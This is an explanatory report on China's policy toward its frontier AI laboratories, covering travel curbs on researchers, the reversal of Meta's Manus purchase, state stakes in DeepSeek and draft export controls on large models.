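# How a security crisis could lead China to put its frontier AI laboratories under direct state control

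## What would direct state control of frontier AI in China mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the laboratories that train them. In China, as in the United States, private companies do most of this work. The Communist Party influences those companies through licences, public money, procurement and informal instructions. Since 2017 it has tended to loosen control when Chinese AI lagged and tighten it when Chinese AI did well. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) divides that history into four periods. The latest began in early 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, released its R1 model, which performed about as well as the best American models.

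Since then officials have treated the people and technology inside these companies as security assets. Singer and Sheehan relate that authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's managers and told headhunters to stop recruiting there. In May 2026 The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, in which unnamed sources said that leading AI staff at private firms must get official approval before they travel abroad. Two months later it carried a Reuters report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), in which anonymous sources said the commerce ministry and several companies had met to discuss limits on foreign access to China's strongest models, including unreleased ones.

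None of this turned a private laboratory into a state one, but it raises the question of how much further Beijing would have to go to control the laboratories directly, and what sort of crisis could lead it to do so. The most extreme form of state control would be a single state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

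### The laboratories

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund he had started with two classmates. He still held 67.4% of the shares in November 2026, down from 81.65% in June, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* lists two state-owned telephone operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the new shareholders. Liang has repeatedly told investors that he is pursuing AGI (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The company publishes its models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

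Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, trains the Qwen family of models. Some are open, while others are closed and available only as a service. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also has both open and closed models. Its Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen are among the most widely used models in China. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, was releasing increasingly capable open models by the end of 2024 and has since bought a stake in DeepSeek.

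The other three are start-ups. Moonshot AI makes Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, called it the largest open model in the world by parameter count. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, offers both open and closed models, and Reuters described its GLM-5.2 as close to the leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. MiniMax also releases models openly. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced in October 2026 that MiniMax and DeepSeek had registered with the authorities to release and license models abroad.

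These companies compete hard, but some are linked by investment. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang wrote in The Wire China in June 2026 that Alibaba had reportedly invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, partly by giving them credits for its cloud.

### The state bodies

The body with the widest remit is the Central Science and Technology Commission, a party organ created in a March 2023 reorganisation. Under the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated, the commission sets national strategic research tasks, arranges the system of national laboratories and coordinates the integration of military and civilian technology. Its director, Ding Xuexiang, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making group.

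Shortly after the commission was created, The Diplomat's *The Party Rules* (2023) forecast that it would soon seek "full and direct control" over research and industrial development in critical technologies, but the powers it gained were narrower. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024) found that the commission could carry out policy and allocate money, unlike most earlier party coordinating groups, and that it had made the industry ministry accept its oversight of National Key R&D Projects. The central government funds those projects, whereas a laboratory funded by a hedge fund's profits or private investors has much less reason to comply. People's Daily Online's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) reported that Ding himself called in January 2026 for companies to play a stronger leading role in innovation.

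Six government departments hold the more specific powers:

- The Ministry of Science and Technology serves as the commission's executive office and drafts national research strategy.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industry and, since a 2023 reshuffle that Trivium China's *MoSTly done* (2023) described, the task of turning new technology into industrial products.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices online content and keeps the register of generative AI services. Companies filed 238 services there in 2024, against 64 in 2023.
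- The Ministry of Commerce decides which technologies companies may export.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, steers investment. In April 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to undo its US$2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.
- The Ministry of State Security runs civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence. At the meetings Reuters described, officials raised the idea of making any leak of proprietary AI technology a national security offence, which would presumably widen this ministry's reach into the laboratories.

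Different bodies therefore control model releases, model exports, research funding and staff investigations. A unified project would need one body with all four powers, and on paper the commission comes closest.

### Five rungs

The state can hold several distinct powers over a laboratory that go beyond licensing but fall short of ownership, and it can acquire one without the others. It helps to rank them by degree of control, with a test for each that an outsider could in principle apply.

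| Rung | Test |
|---|---|
| Steering | Can the laboratory's managers turn down an official request and go on training models, even if they lose money or a licence by it? |
| State custody of people and model weights | Do researchers need official permission to go abroad, and does the company need it before weights leave the country? |
| State allocation of compute | Does an official body decide how many advanced chips each laboratory may use, including chips the company bought itself? |
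| State direction of research | Does an official body choose what the laboratory trains next and who may use the result? |
| Merger or state ownership | Do several laboratories answer to one state-appointed head, or does the state hold a controlling stake? |

Direct state control means that the state decides what a laboratory trains, who works there and who may use the model. The custody rung gives the state part of this control, since researchers who cannot leave have fewer places to work. Full control begins when the state directs the research. On the top rung, merger and ownership are separate decisions, so Beijing could put the staff, chips and models of two companies under one command without buying either, or buy both and let them keep competing.

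All seven laboratories are on the steering rung, where the state can strongly influence technical choices without ordering a laboratory to train anything. DeepSeek has reportedly adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which the government would like to see replace American ones. Zhang interprets the national AI fund's plan to invest in DeepSeek as a way to tie the company more closely to Chinese suppliers.

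China has reached part of the second rung. The travel approvals meet the test for some researchers, though outsiders do not know how many. Custody of weights is less settled, because the export rules that would cover the largest models were still a draft in October 2026. The state can only take custody of weights that a company has not yet published. Kimi K3's, for example, are already on computers around the world and cannot be recalled. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry's spokesperson as saying the controls would not cover technology already released as open source.

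For compute, the test of direct state control is whether officials can take chips away from a laboratory. China's current five-year plan provides for public purchase and leasing of computing power and for a national system to monitor and dispatch it, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026). A government that rents out computing power can favour some customers over others, but this is still steering as long as Alibaba and ByteDance can buy and run their own machines as they please.

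State direction of research would be the hardest change to detect. An instruction to train a particular model need not appear in any published rule, and the company would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Outsiders would more likely infer it from odd behaviour, such as a laboratory dropping a profitable product or ceasing to publish without explanation. A change of ownership is much easier to see because it shows up in company registries. Beijing still creates state companies in this field. In October 2026 it set up China National Data Group, a centrally owned enterprise that will pool and sell access to data, as reported in The News' *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. It has done nothing comparable with a company that trains frontier models.

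A government acting quickly in a crisis might not go through the levels of state control in order. It could appoint a head for a joint project before working out how to ration chips.

### Command without ownership

Share ownership alone does not show who controls a laboratory. Ownership is a bundle of rights, and a government can remove the important ones and leave the rest. A controlling shareholder appoints the managers, collects the profits and can sell the company, but someone else may still decide whether the product can go on sale, whether the chief scientist can travel and whether a foreign buyer can have the technology.

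At DeepSeek, for example, Liang's two-thirds stake lets him outvote all the other investors combined, but he cannot license a covered model abroad on his own authority. Interim rules that the commerce ministry announced on 16 October 2026 require a Chinese company to register before it sells or licenses any of the listed technologies abroad, or passes control of them to a foreign entity (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). The planning agency intervened more bluntly in the Manus deal, making a willing buyer and willing sellers reverse it after they had agreed a price.

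Under a very different legal system, too, a government can control who uses AI models it does not own. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company in which the models were wholly outside government ownership. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily switched the models off for everyone.

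The Cairo Review article replaces the word "nationalization" with narrower questions about who holds a model, who decides on its release and who may have access. By those measures, the state can control a laboratory even while its founder remains the largest shareholder. Whether it does depends on who prevails when the founder and an official disagree, and such disputes rarely become public in China.

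### Steering and seizure

The Cairo Review article, published in June 2026, also gives the clearest account of why Beijing might stop short of taking the laboratories over. It argues that China's government has the power to do so, but has less need than Washington to resort to formal seizure because it already has so many other ways to shape what companies do. The article therefore calls the common assumption in Washington that Beijing could nationalise the laboratories overnight partly true but mostly misleading. It expects "state steering" rather than seizure, with Beijing using public computing centres, procurement, standards and joint projects with state firms to support and confine private laboratories, because a blunt takeover could drive away the researchers who make them worth having.

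On this account, Beijing would consider harder measures in five situations. The first is that a single indispensable laboratory or model resists state guidance. The second is a major safety or political incident, such as serious cyber misuse or large-scale unrest. The third is a war or acute crisis over Taiwan, with the American military, or through sanctions that threaten China's access to compute. The fourth is that the United States or its allies cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's. The fifth is that the state loses control of computing power, for example because laboratories train on offshore clusters or rely on foreign capital.

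The list is one analyst's judgement. The article cites no Chinese document that names these conditions, and nobody has yet seen most of them tested on an AI company. The list is still useful because each condition is something people could see happen.

The distinction between steering and seizure is less useful. The article argues that even under those conditions, Beijing would probably first tighten licensing, require government access to models, control the allocation of compute and issue direct administrative instructions, keeping formal nationalisation in reserve in case these measures failed. But a laboratory is already under direct state control if the state rations its chips and instructs its managers on what to train. A reader who accepts the article's argument could therefore expect Beijing to take direct control of the laboratories without taking ownership of them.

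Some of these tools have also appeared without any declared emergency. The article lists restrictions on overseas access to models among the likely first moves in a crisis. Four months after it came out, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on the most advanced models, citing the danger that malicious groups could use AI to attack infrastructure and defence systems. By then, Reuters' sources had described deep official worry about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. The proposal could be an early response to the fourth condition, an American lead in a dangerous capability. It could equally be the routine tightening that Singer and Sheehan would predict whenever Chinese AI is doing well, since the controls would look much the same in either case.

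## What do the travel restrictions on AI staff show?

Chinese officials began discouraging AI staff from going abroad early in 2025, about a year before Anthropic's Mythos, a dangerous American model, gave them cause for concern. The curbs have since spread from one company to several, and from employees to some of their families. Almost everything known about them comes from unnamed sources. The main published rule, a regulation on leaving and entering China that took effect in September 2026, covers less than the press reports describe.

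### DeepSeek in March 2025

The first reports of travel restrictions came in early March 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, when the Wall Street Journal wrote that Chinese authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travel to the United States. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, officials feared that experts would leak sensitive information, that American companies would buy valuable technology, or that a foreign government would detain executives as a bargaining chip. The warning also covered travel to American allies, but it allowed for trips that were absolutely necessary.

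Soon afterwards, Osawa and Liu reported stricter measures at DeepSeek itself in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. Three people familiar with the company told them that its executives had forbidden some of the staff developing its models to travel abroad freely, and two others said that the Zhejiang government was screening investors. NDTV, drawing on the same article, wrote that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research staff so that they could not leave the country without approval.

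Other outlets blurred the difference between a company rule and a state order. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* attributed the rule to the state in its headline and described High-Flyer as compelled to store the documents. The Decoder left open whether the state was behind the rule, and this remains unresolved. The stated aim suggests official involvement. ForkLog quoted it as stopping leaks of information that might "constitute commercial or even state secrets", and only the state decides what counts as a state secret. Even so, managers whose start-up had suddenly become a national showpiece might have taken the precaution without an order. A provincial official could also have given the order by telephone, which would leave no public trace.

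The rule can't have applied to many people. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, according to The Decoder, and the rule covered only some of those who worked on models.

### Manus

A year later the state restricted the travel of two named people while reviewing the sale of their company. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with several steps, such as browsing the internet and writing a report. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the company raised US$75 million in May 2025 in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and reincorporated in Singapore, which allowed it to avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI. Meta bought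 it at the end of December for about US$2 billion.

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese law on export control, technology trade and overseas investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China. The Financial Times reported this, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. When The Straits Times relayed the story in *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, neither man had been charged, the review was in its early stages, and regulators could still decide not to intervene. Meta said the purchase fully complied with the law.

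The exit bans came before any finding against the deal, and they look harsh for the suspected offence. FrenchWeb's *La Chine interdit de sortie de territoire les fondateurs de MANUS* noted that any irregularities would mainly involve failures to file paperwork, which do not usually bring severe penalties. The two men could still travel freely within China.

The NDRC ordered the purchase unwound in April. The authorities gave no specific reasons, according to Herald Business, though observers widely took the order as an attempt to keep AI talent and intellectual property from passing to an American company. Meta complied over the next few months. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind the product down, while the founders sought US$1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus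 told users that it was returning to independent operation and would delete some users' data generated since 29 December, the date of Meta's purchase (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

Manus had its headquarters in Singapore and its buyer, Meta, was American, so much of what Beijing wanted to control was outside China. Beijing could still reach the founders, who had come when summoned, and a few affiliated companies still registered in China. It is unclear how much the travel bans influenced Meta. But the case shows why officials who want to stop a technology from leaving might start with the people who made it, because a company can move its registration abroad in a few weeks while its founders still have family, colleagues and business at home.

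Once the foreign buyer was gone, Manus resumed business as an independent firm. None of the reports describes the state taking a stake, appointing a manager or telling the company what to build. Manus is an easier target than the frontier laboratories, because it makes an application and does not compete to train the most capable models. The case is good evidence that Beijing will hold people in China to prevent a sale, but weak evidence about whether it would take over a laboratory.

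### Official approval for travel

Unlike the DeepSeek story, Bloomberg's May 2026 report on travel approvals attributed the restrictions to government agencies. Its sources said the restrictions applied to people who did advanced AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek and whom the state considered strategically important. Reuters relayed the story the same day in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026), but said it could not immediately verify the report.

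Accounts of how the approval works are less reliable. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* described engineers handing their passports to their employers, which firms sometimes presented as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. That would fit what happened at DeepSeek and explain why it is unclear who issued the rule there. However, the article dates the DeepSeek episode to 2026, a year late, so it is a weak source for details that other reports lack.

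On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that spouses, children and other direct relatives of certain AI and chip executives now needed Beijing's approval even for short trips. The executives included prominent start-up founders and the heads of strategically important companies. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that departments had already notified several people and that they expected officials to add names over time. They did not know whether the rule would cover the families of everyone already under the May restrictions. The industry ministry did not respond to a request for comment.

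Both reports come from one news organisation and rely on unnamed sources, so the second should not count as independent confirmation of the first. The September report is more specific, since it describes officials contacting particular individuals. No Chinese official has publicly confirmed either report.

### The exit-and-entry regulation

The regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 is a different kind of evidence, because anyone can read it. Premier Li Qiang signed it as a decree of the State Council, China's cabinet, and the government published it on 31 July. Article 4 lists three grounds on which the authorities may bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. The table follows the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), which prints the Chinese beside the English. An AI model made the translation, and the newsletter's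 staff edited it.

| Ground for an exit ban | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Unlawful or criminal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years from the person's return to China |
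| Breach of export-control, technology-trade or other regulations that may endanger industrial or technological security | State Council departments, including the commerce ministry | No term stated |

The third ground is the one that matters for AI staff, and it is the only one without a time limit. Under this article, a researcher who breaks a technology-export rule could therefore in principle face a longer ban than one who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security, for which the maximum is three years.

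Article 6 requires the deciding authority to tell the person in writing the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge the ban, but "the person need not be notified" where notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. The commerce ministry would impose a technology ban to protect security, so it could probably invoke this exception in many of the cases where an AI researcher would most want an explanation. Border officers must still tell the traveller whatever the deciding authority has instructed them to pass on, which might be very little. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that people under other exit bans already often learn of them only when they try to travel. It also cites Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group in Spain, which counted some 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025, ten times as many as five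 years earlier. The count excludes bans that ministries impose without a court.

Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about how broadly the third ground applies. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, argue that the authorities must show both that the person broke a relevant rule and that the breach may endanger industrial or technological security, so nobody can be barred from leaving merely because of their occupation or employer. An unnamed professor at the People's Police University agreed in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). But CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note by a Japanese trade-control body, treats Article 4 as a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if no specific export-control law was broken. It cites the Manus bans as an example of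 what the authorities were already doing.

The wording supports the Chinese lawyers' reading. The article applies to a citizen who violates export-control, technology-trade or other regulations "in ways that may endanger national industrial security or technological security", so a breach has to come first. Officials still have a lot of discretion, because the phrase "or other regulations" does not specify which ones and the ministry needs only to judge that harm is possible. A breach may also become easier to find, because the commerce ministry's October proposals would add 40 entries to its list of controlled technologies, many of them in AI, as ChinaTalk reported.

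Preventing technology leaks is an official aim of China's exit and entry regulation, not only a foreign reading of it. In a question-and-answer text published by Zhitongcaijing (2026), officials from the responsible ministries named people who go abroad and then illegally transfer technology as one of the problems that had prompted the rules, alongside fraud and cross-border gambling. Other official statements described the purpose more mildly. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced that the regulation would standardise border administration, protect travellers' rights and "safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests". The immigration administration told Global Times that the rules would not affect ordinary tourism, study or business and were not meant to impose new controls on ordinary citizens.

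The regulation does not, however, explain the curbs that Bloomberg described. Song and Guan stress that it creates no new system of approval for leaving the country. It lets a ministry stop someone who has broken a rule. The reported curbs require people who are not accused of anything to ask permission, and the September version extends that duty to their spouses and children. Officials must be relying either on some other authority (perhaps unpublished instructions or the older exit law, which already allowed bans on security grounds) or on companies' willingness to enforce official requests.

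Some of that pressure could work without a legal ban. Writing about public officials, Song and Guan distinguish an employer's internal rules, such as keeping passports in a safe, from a formal order that border police enforce. Breaking the employer's rule is normally an internal matter. If the same distinction holds at private companies, an AI engineer who still had a passport could board a plane unless a ministry had issued an order against that person. But the engineer would be risking a career and, from September, perhaps their family's freedom to travel.

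### What is new

China has restricted the travel of people with sensitive knowledge for decades. Nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies have long needed permission to travel, and Bloomberg reports that their families face similar limits. CNA's *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect* cites a 2023 Reuters report that civil servants and employees of state-linked enterprises were facing tighter limits on private trips abroad. China therefore followed an established practice when it extended the restrictions to AI executives' families in September 2026.

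*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) identifies the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private companies as the new elements of the travel restrictions. The old rules worked mainly because the state employed the people it wanted to keep. A state oil company can monitor its managers' foreign trips, and the party can end their careers. China's leading AI engineers mostly made their names after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, at large technology groups and start-ups that were not state employers and, in many cases, had no state investment. The simplest explanation for the curbs is that Beijing wanted the same control over these engineers that it already had over nuclear scientists, and had to get it through companies it did not own.

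The number of people under the curbs is unknown. Nusca said in May that the criteria were unclear and might depend on seniority or role. The Next Web wrote of several thousand researchers across the industry as the controls spread, but gave no source. Bloomberg's sources in September spoke of "several" people whom officials had told about family travel. It is unclear from the reports whether the rule covers a few dozen founders and chief scientists, which would protect the most important secrets, or thousands of researchers, which would come close to putting the whole profession on a state register.

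### Fear of leaks, or a first step towards a state project?

Most of the evidence fits a fear of losing people and secrets. In March 2025, officials reportedly cited leaks, foreign acquisitions and detention abroad as their reasons. The Manus order concerned a foreign acquisition. Bloomberg's sources described the family rule as a way to stop know-how flowing to the United States, though Bloomberg cautioned that the restrictions on AI staff were not necessarily linked to Manus. The restrictions cover chip executives as well as AI researchers, which fits an effort to protect a whole supply chain better than an effort to staff one laboratory. Singh's *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows* reports the consultancy Eurasia Group's view that the NDRC's tougher rules on outbound investment also aim to prevent the loss of critical technology and talent.

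A government could let a company give its models away and still want to keep the company's engineers at home. Open weights let outsiders run a model, but they don't reveal everything about how the laboratory trained it, what failed along the way or what it is building next. The engineers know those things, so a rival would learn more by hiring a few of them than by downloading the model.

The travel curbs alone can't show whether the government is only trying to prevent leaks or is preparing to merge the laboratories, because a government planning a merger would probably impose the same curbs to keep its best researchers from leaving for California. The two motives would lead to different treatment of staff inside China. A government worried only about leaks has no reason to care whether a researcher moves from Alibaba to Moonshot, but one assembling a joint project would want a say in that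 move, and would sooner or later start assigning people to tasks or lending them from one company to another.

The reports contain almost nothing of this kind. In the closest case, the Zhejiang authorities reportedly told headhunters to stay away from DeepSeek. That limits where researchers can work inside the country, but it kept a team together under its existing managers, whereas a merger would break teams up and put them under new ones. Under the travel curbs, companies can still compete for one another's staff, and officials gain no say over research.

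The travel restrictions make a later takeover easier. To decide who needs approval, officials must identify the most important people at each private laboratory, and Bloomberg's sources say the list will grow. Companies also get used to taking instructions about specific employees. In a crisis, the government would already know whom it needed, and most of them would still be in China. But officials might have made the same list without planning a merger, just as a country that registers its doctors for ordinary reasons can call them up in a war.

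## What other powers does the state already hold over the laboratories?

Travel curbs keep researchers in the country but give officials no say over what those researchers build or where the results go. The government has four other instruments for that, none of them designed for running a laboratory: state money in the laboratories, export rules for their technology, a licensing system for the services they offer in China, and laws that oblige them to help the security services.

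### State money

DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a government-backed fund set up in early 2025, put in about US$150 million. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal report based on people familiar with the deal, the fund had planned a much larger role and at one point meant to lead the round. Liang led it himself, investing about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised, as Jiang reported. It is unclear whether Liang turned down a larger investment or the fund decided against making one.

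The fund still got better terms than anyone else. Most outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that they received no votes and cannot sell for five years. The state fund bought its shares directly, with votes. It is also exempt from the five-year lock-up, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which notes that Reuters could not verify the terms. The fund has little voting power, because the round valued DeepSeek at about US$59 billion and its US$150 million bought roughly 0.25% of the company. But the fund is a shareholder of DeepSeek itself, while the other investors have a claim only on the partnership, and Chinese company law lets shareholders inspect a company's minutes and accounts.

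More state investors joined the second round in November 2026. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. Registry data in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) show that the new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a single partnership. That is close to the 17.1% implied by the reported terms, 105.5 billion yuan raised at a valuation of 615.5 billion. It is also consistent with the fall in Liang's stake from 81.65% in June to 67.4% in November, since selling 17.3% of the enlarged company to others would have left him with 67.5%.

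Press reports put the state investors' part of the round at about 27%. The sum is then short:

- 27% of 17.3% is about 4.7% of the company.
- The national AI fund's 0.25% from June, diluted by the new shares, adds about 0.2%.
- Together, state investors hold about 5% of DeepSeek.

The 27% is the least certain figure here. Yicai Global names two large contributors with clear state links, China Mobile and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities, and each supplied about 7.7% of the round. The rest of the 27% would have to come from China Telecom and from investors whose state ownership is harder to trace. If only the two large contributors count as state investors, the round gave the state 2.7% of the company.

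A 5% stake is too small to control DeepSeek. Under Chinese company law, a shareholder with two-thirds of the votes can change the articles of association, issue new shares or approve a merger even if every other shareholder objects, and Liang has just over two-thirds. Another funding round of the same size would reduce his shareholding to about 56%, although he might keep a larger share of the votes if he also manages the investors' partnerships. The state's holding is also divided among bodies that invest for different reasons. China Mobile sells computing power and would like DeepSeek as a customer, while a brokerage mostly wants a return.

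A small stake can still carry a lot of influence. In 2021 a fund linked to the cyberspace regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of the three directors. Such a holding, which comes with a board seat or a veto, is known as a golden share. Reports on DeepSeek's two funding rounds mention votes for the national fund but no board seat or veto. Even without either, the party appoints the heads of China Mobile and China Telecom, so it could have them act together. A company short of chips also has reason to listen to shareholders that own data centres. Mint's report suggests that DeepSeek probably hoped its new investors would help it secure more domestic computing power.

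Foreign money is becoming less available as an alternative to state funding. US Treasury rules in force since January 2025 bar Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The largest Chinese training runs used about twice that, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that the data provider Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026).

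That figure covers the whole market, and the frontier laboratories are not typical of it. DeepSeek reportedly doubled its fundraising target because investor demand was so high, and Alibaba and ByteDance can fund research from their own profits. A start-up with neither fame nor a profitable parent is more likely to depend on state money.

### Technology exports

Since 2001 the commerce ministry has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In recent years it has mostly added fields in which China leads. CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), notes that the July 2025 revision added battery manufacturing. AI entered the catalogue in 2020, when Beijing added algorithms after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business, according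 to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

Announcement 48, which the commerce and science ministries issued on 16 October 2026, would bring the laboratories' main products into the catalogue. It proposes 40 new entries, 23 of them in AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts six AI entries that would ban exports and 17 that would require a licence. The ministry described the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told Bloomberg that it was "more than routine maintenance", because it covers industries where China has a growing lead.

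| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, above set thresholds | Ban |
| High-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems | Ban |
| Models offered as services after training on China's "core data" | Ban |
| Models offered as services after training on "important data" | Licence, with exceptions |
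| Weights, source code and other core technology of the largest or best models | Licence |
| AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks | Licence |
| Design of certain AI chips and memory chips | Licence |
| Technology for linking and scheduling more than 10,000 AI chips | Licence |

The table draws on *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin. Core data and important data are legal categories for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy, and core data is the more sensitive category. The proposal treats a model as a product of the data it was trained on, so a model can fall under these entries even if the data never leave China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models whose training data contain no more than 0.1% important data, if the developer also meets several safety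 conditions.

The entry on the largest and best models matters most for the frontier laboratories. It covers any model that meets one of three tests: at least 10^26 floating-point operations of training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. (Bloomberg's report combined the parameter test with the one for important data, but both law firms and ChinaTalk treat them as separate.) Under ChinaTalk's reading, a company would need a licence to send abroad the finished weights, key intermediate versions of the model, its architecture, or the methods for training it and running it faster.

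No released Chinese model is thought to have reached 10^26 operations, but some do meet the parameter test. ChinaTalk lists four models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Chinese laboratories often use mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the network works on any given request, so their models can be very large without needing much training compute. A laboratory could avoid the test by stopping just short of 2 trillion parameters, but Alibaba has announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion.

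The ranking test gives officials the most discretion. A model meets it by ranking in the world's top ten for overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety or training efficiency. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and rankings often differ. A strong model from DeepSeek or Z.ai with fewer than 2 trillion parameters could therefore still need a licence, and the company might not know this in advance.

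#### Open weights and online access

The draft is much milder on the usual ways Chinese companies reach foreign users. A spokesperson explained in the commerce ministry's question-and-answer statement that the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or an interface for programmers, with the model on the company's servers | No licence |
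| As a small version that runs on the user's own device | No licence |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| By publishing new weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Weights or research already public | Outside the controls |

Publishing weights gives them away for good, whereas online access leaves them with the company, which can cut a customer off at any time. The ministry says publishing nevertheless gets an automatic licence because China wants to support open-source AI, which makes sense for a government trying to win users for Chinese models. The company still has to file for the licence before publishing, so officials would learn about each major release in advance. If they later decided that a particular model was too dangerous to publish, they would only have to stop granting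 the licence automatically.

That part is not yet in force. The interim duty to register transfers abroad is in force, and it also covers deals already under way on 16 October. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a rule in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks the ministry is collecting data before it decides what to license. It also thinks the duty to register a change to foreign ownership is a response to Manus. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to capture open releases.

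Registering differs from obtaining a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, because it tells the ministry what a company intends to do and does not by itself require the ministry's consent. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and published weights within six days of the announcement, according to a state-media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had an interest in showing that the new procedure was painless.

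#### From the July talks to the October draft

The draft is narrower than what officials discussed in July, when talks on foreign access to the best models involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, among others, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In October the ministry did not restrict online access from abroad, and it said it had consulted the main companies before publishing the draft. The companies may have persuaded officials that cutting off foreign customers would cost too much, or officials may be keeping that measure in reserve. If the companies did persuade them, that is some evidence that the state steers its laboratories rather than commanding them, since a government in command would have less need to bargain.

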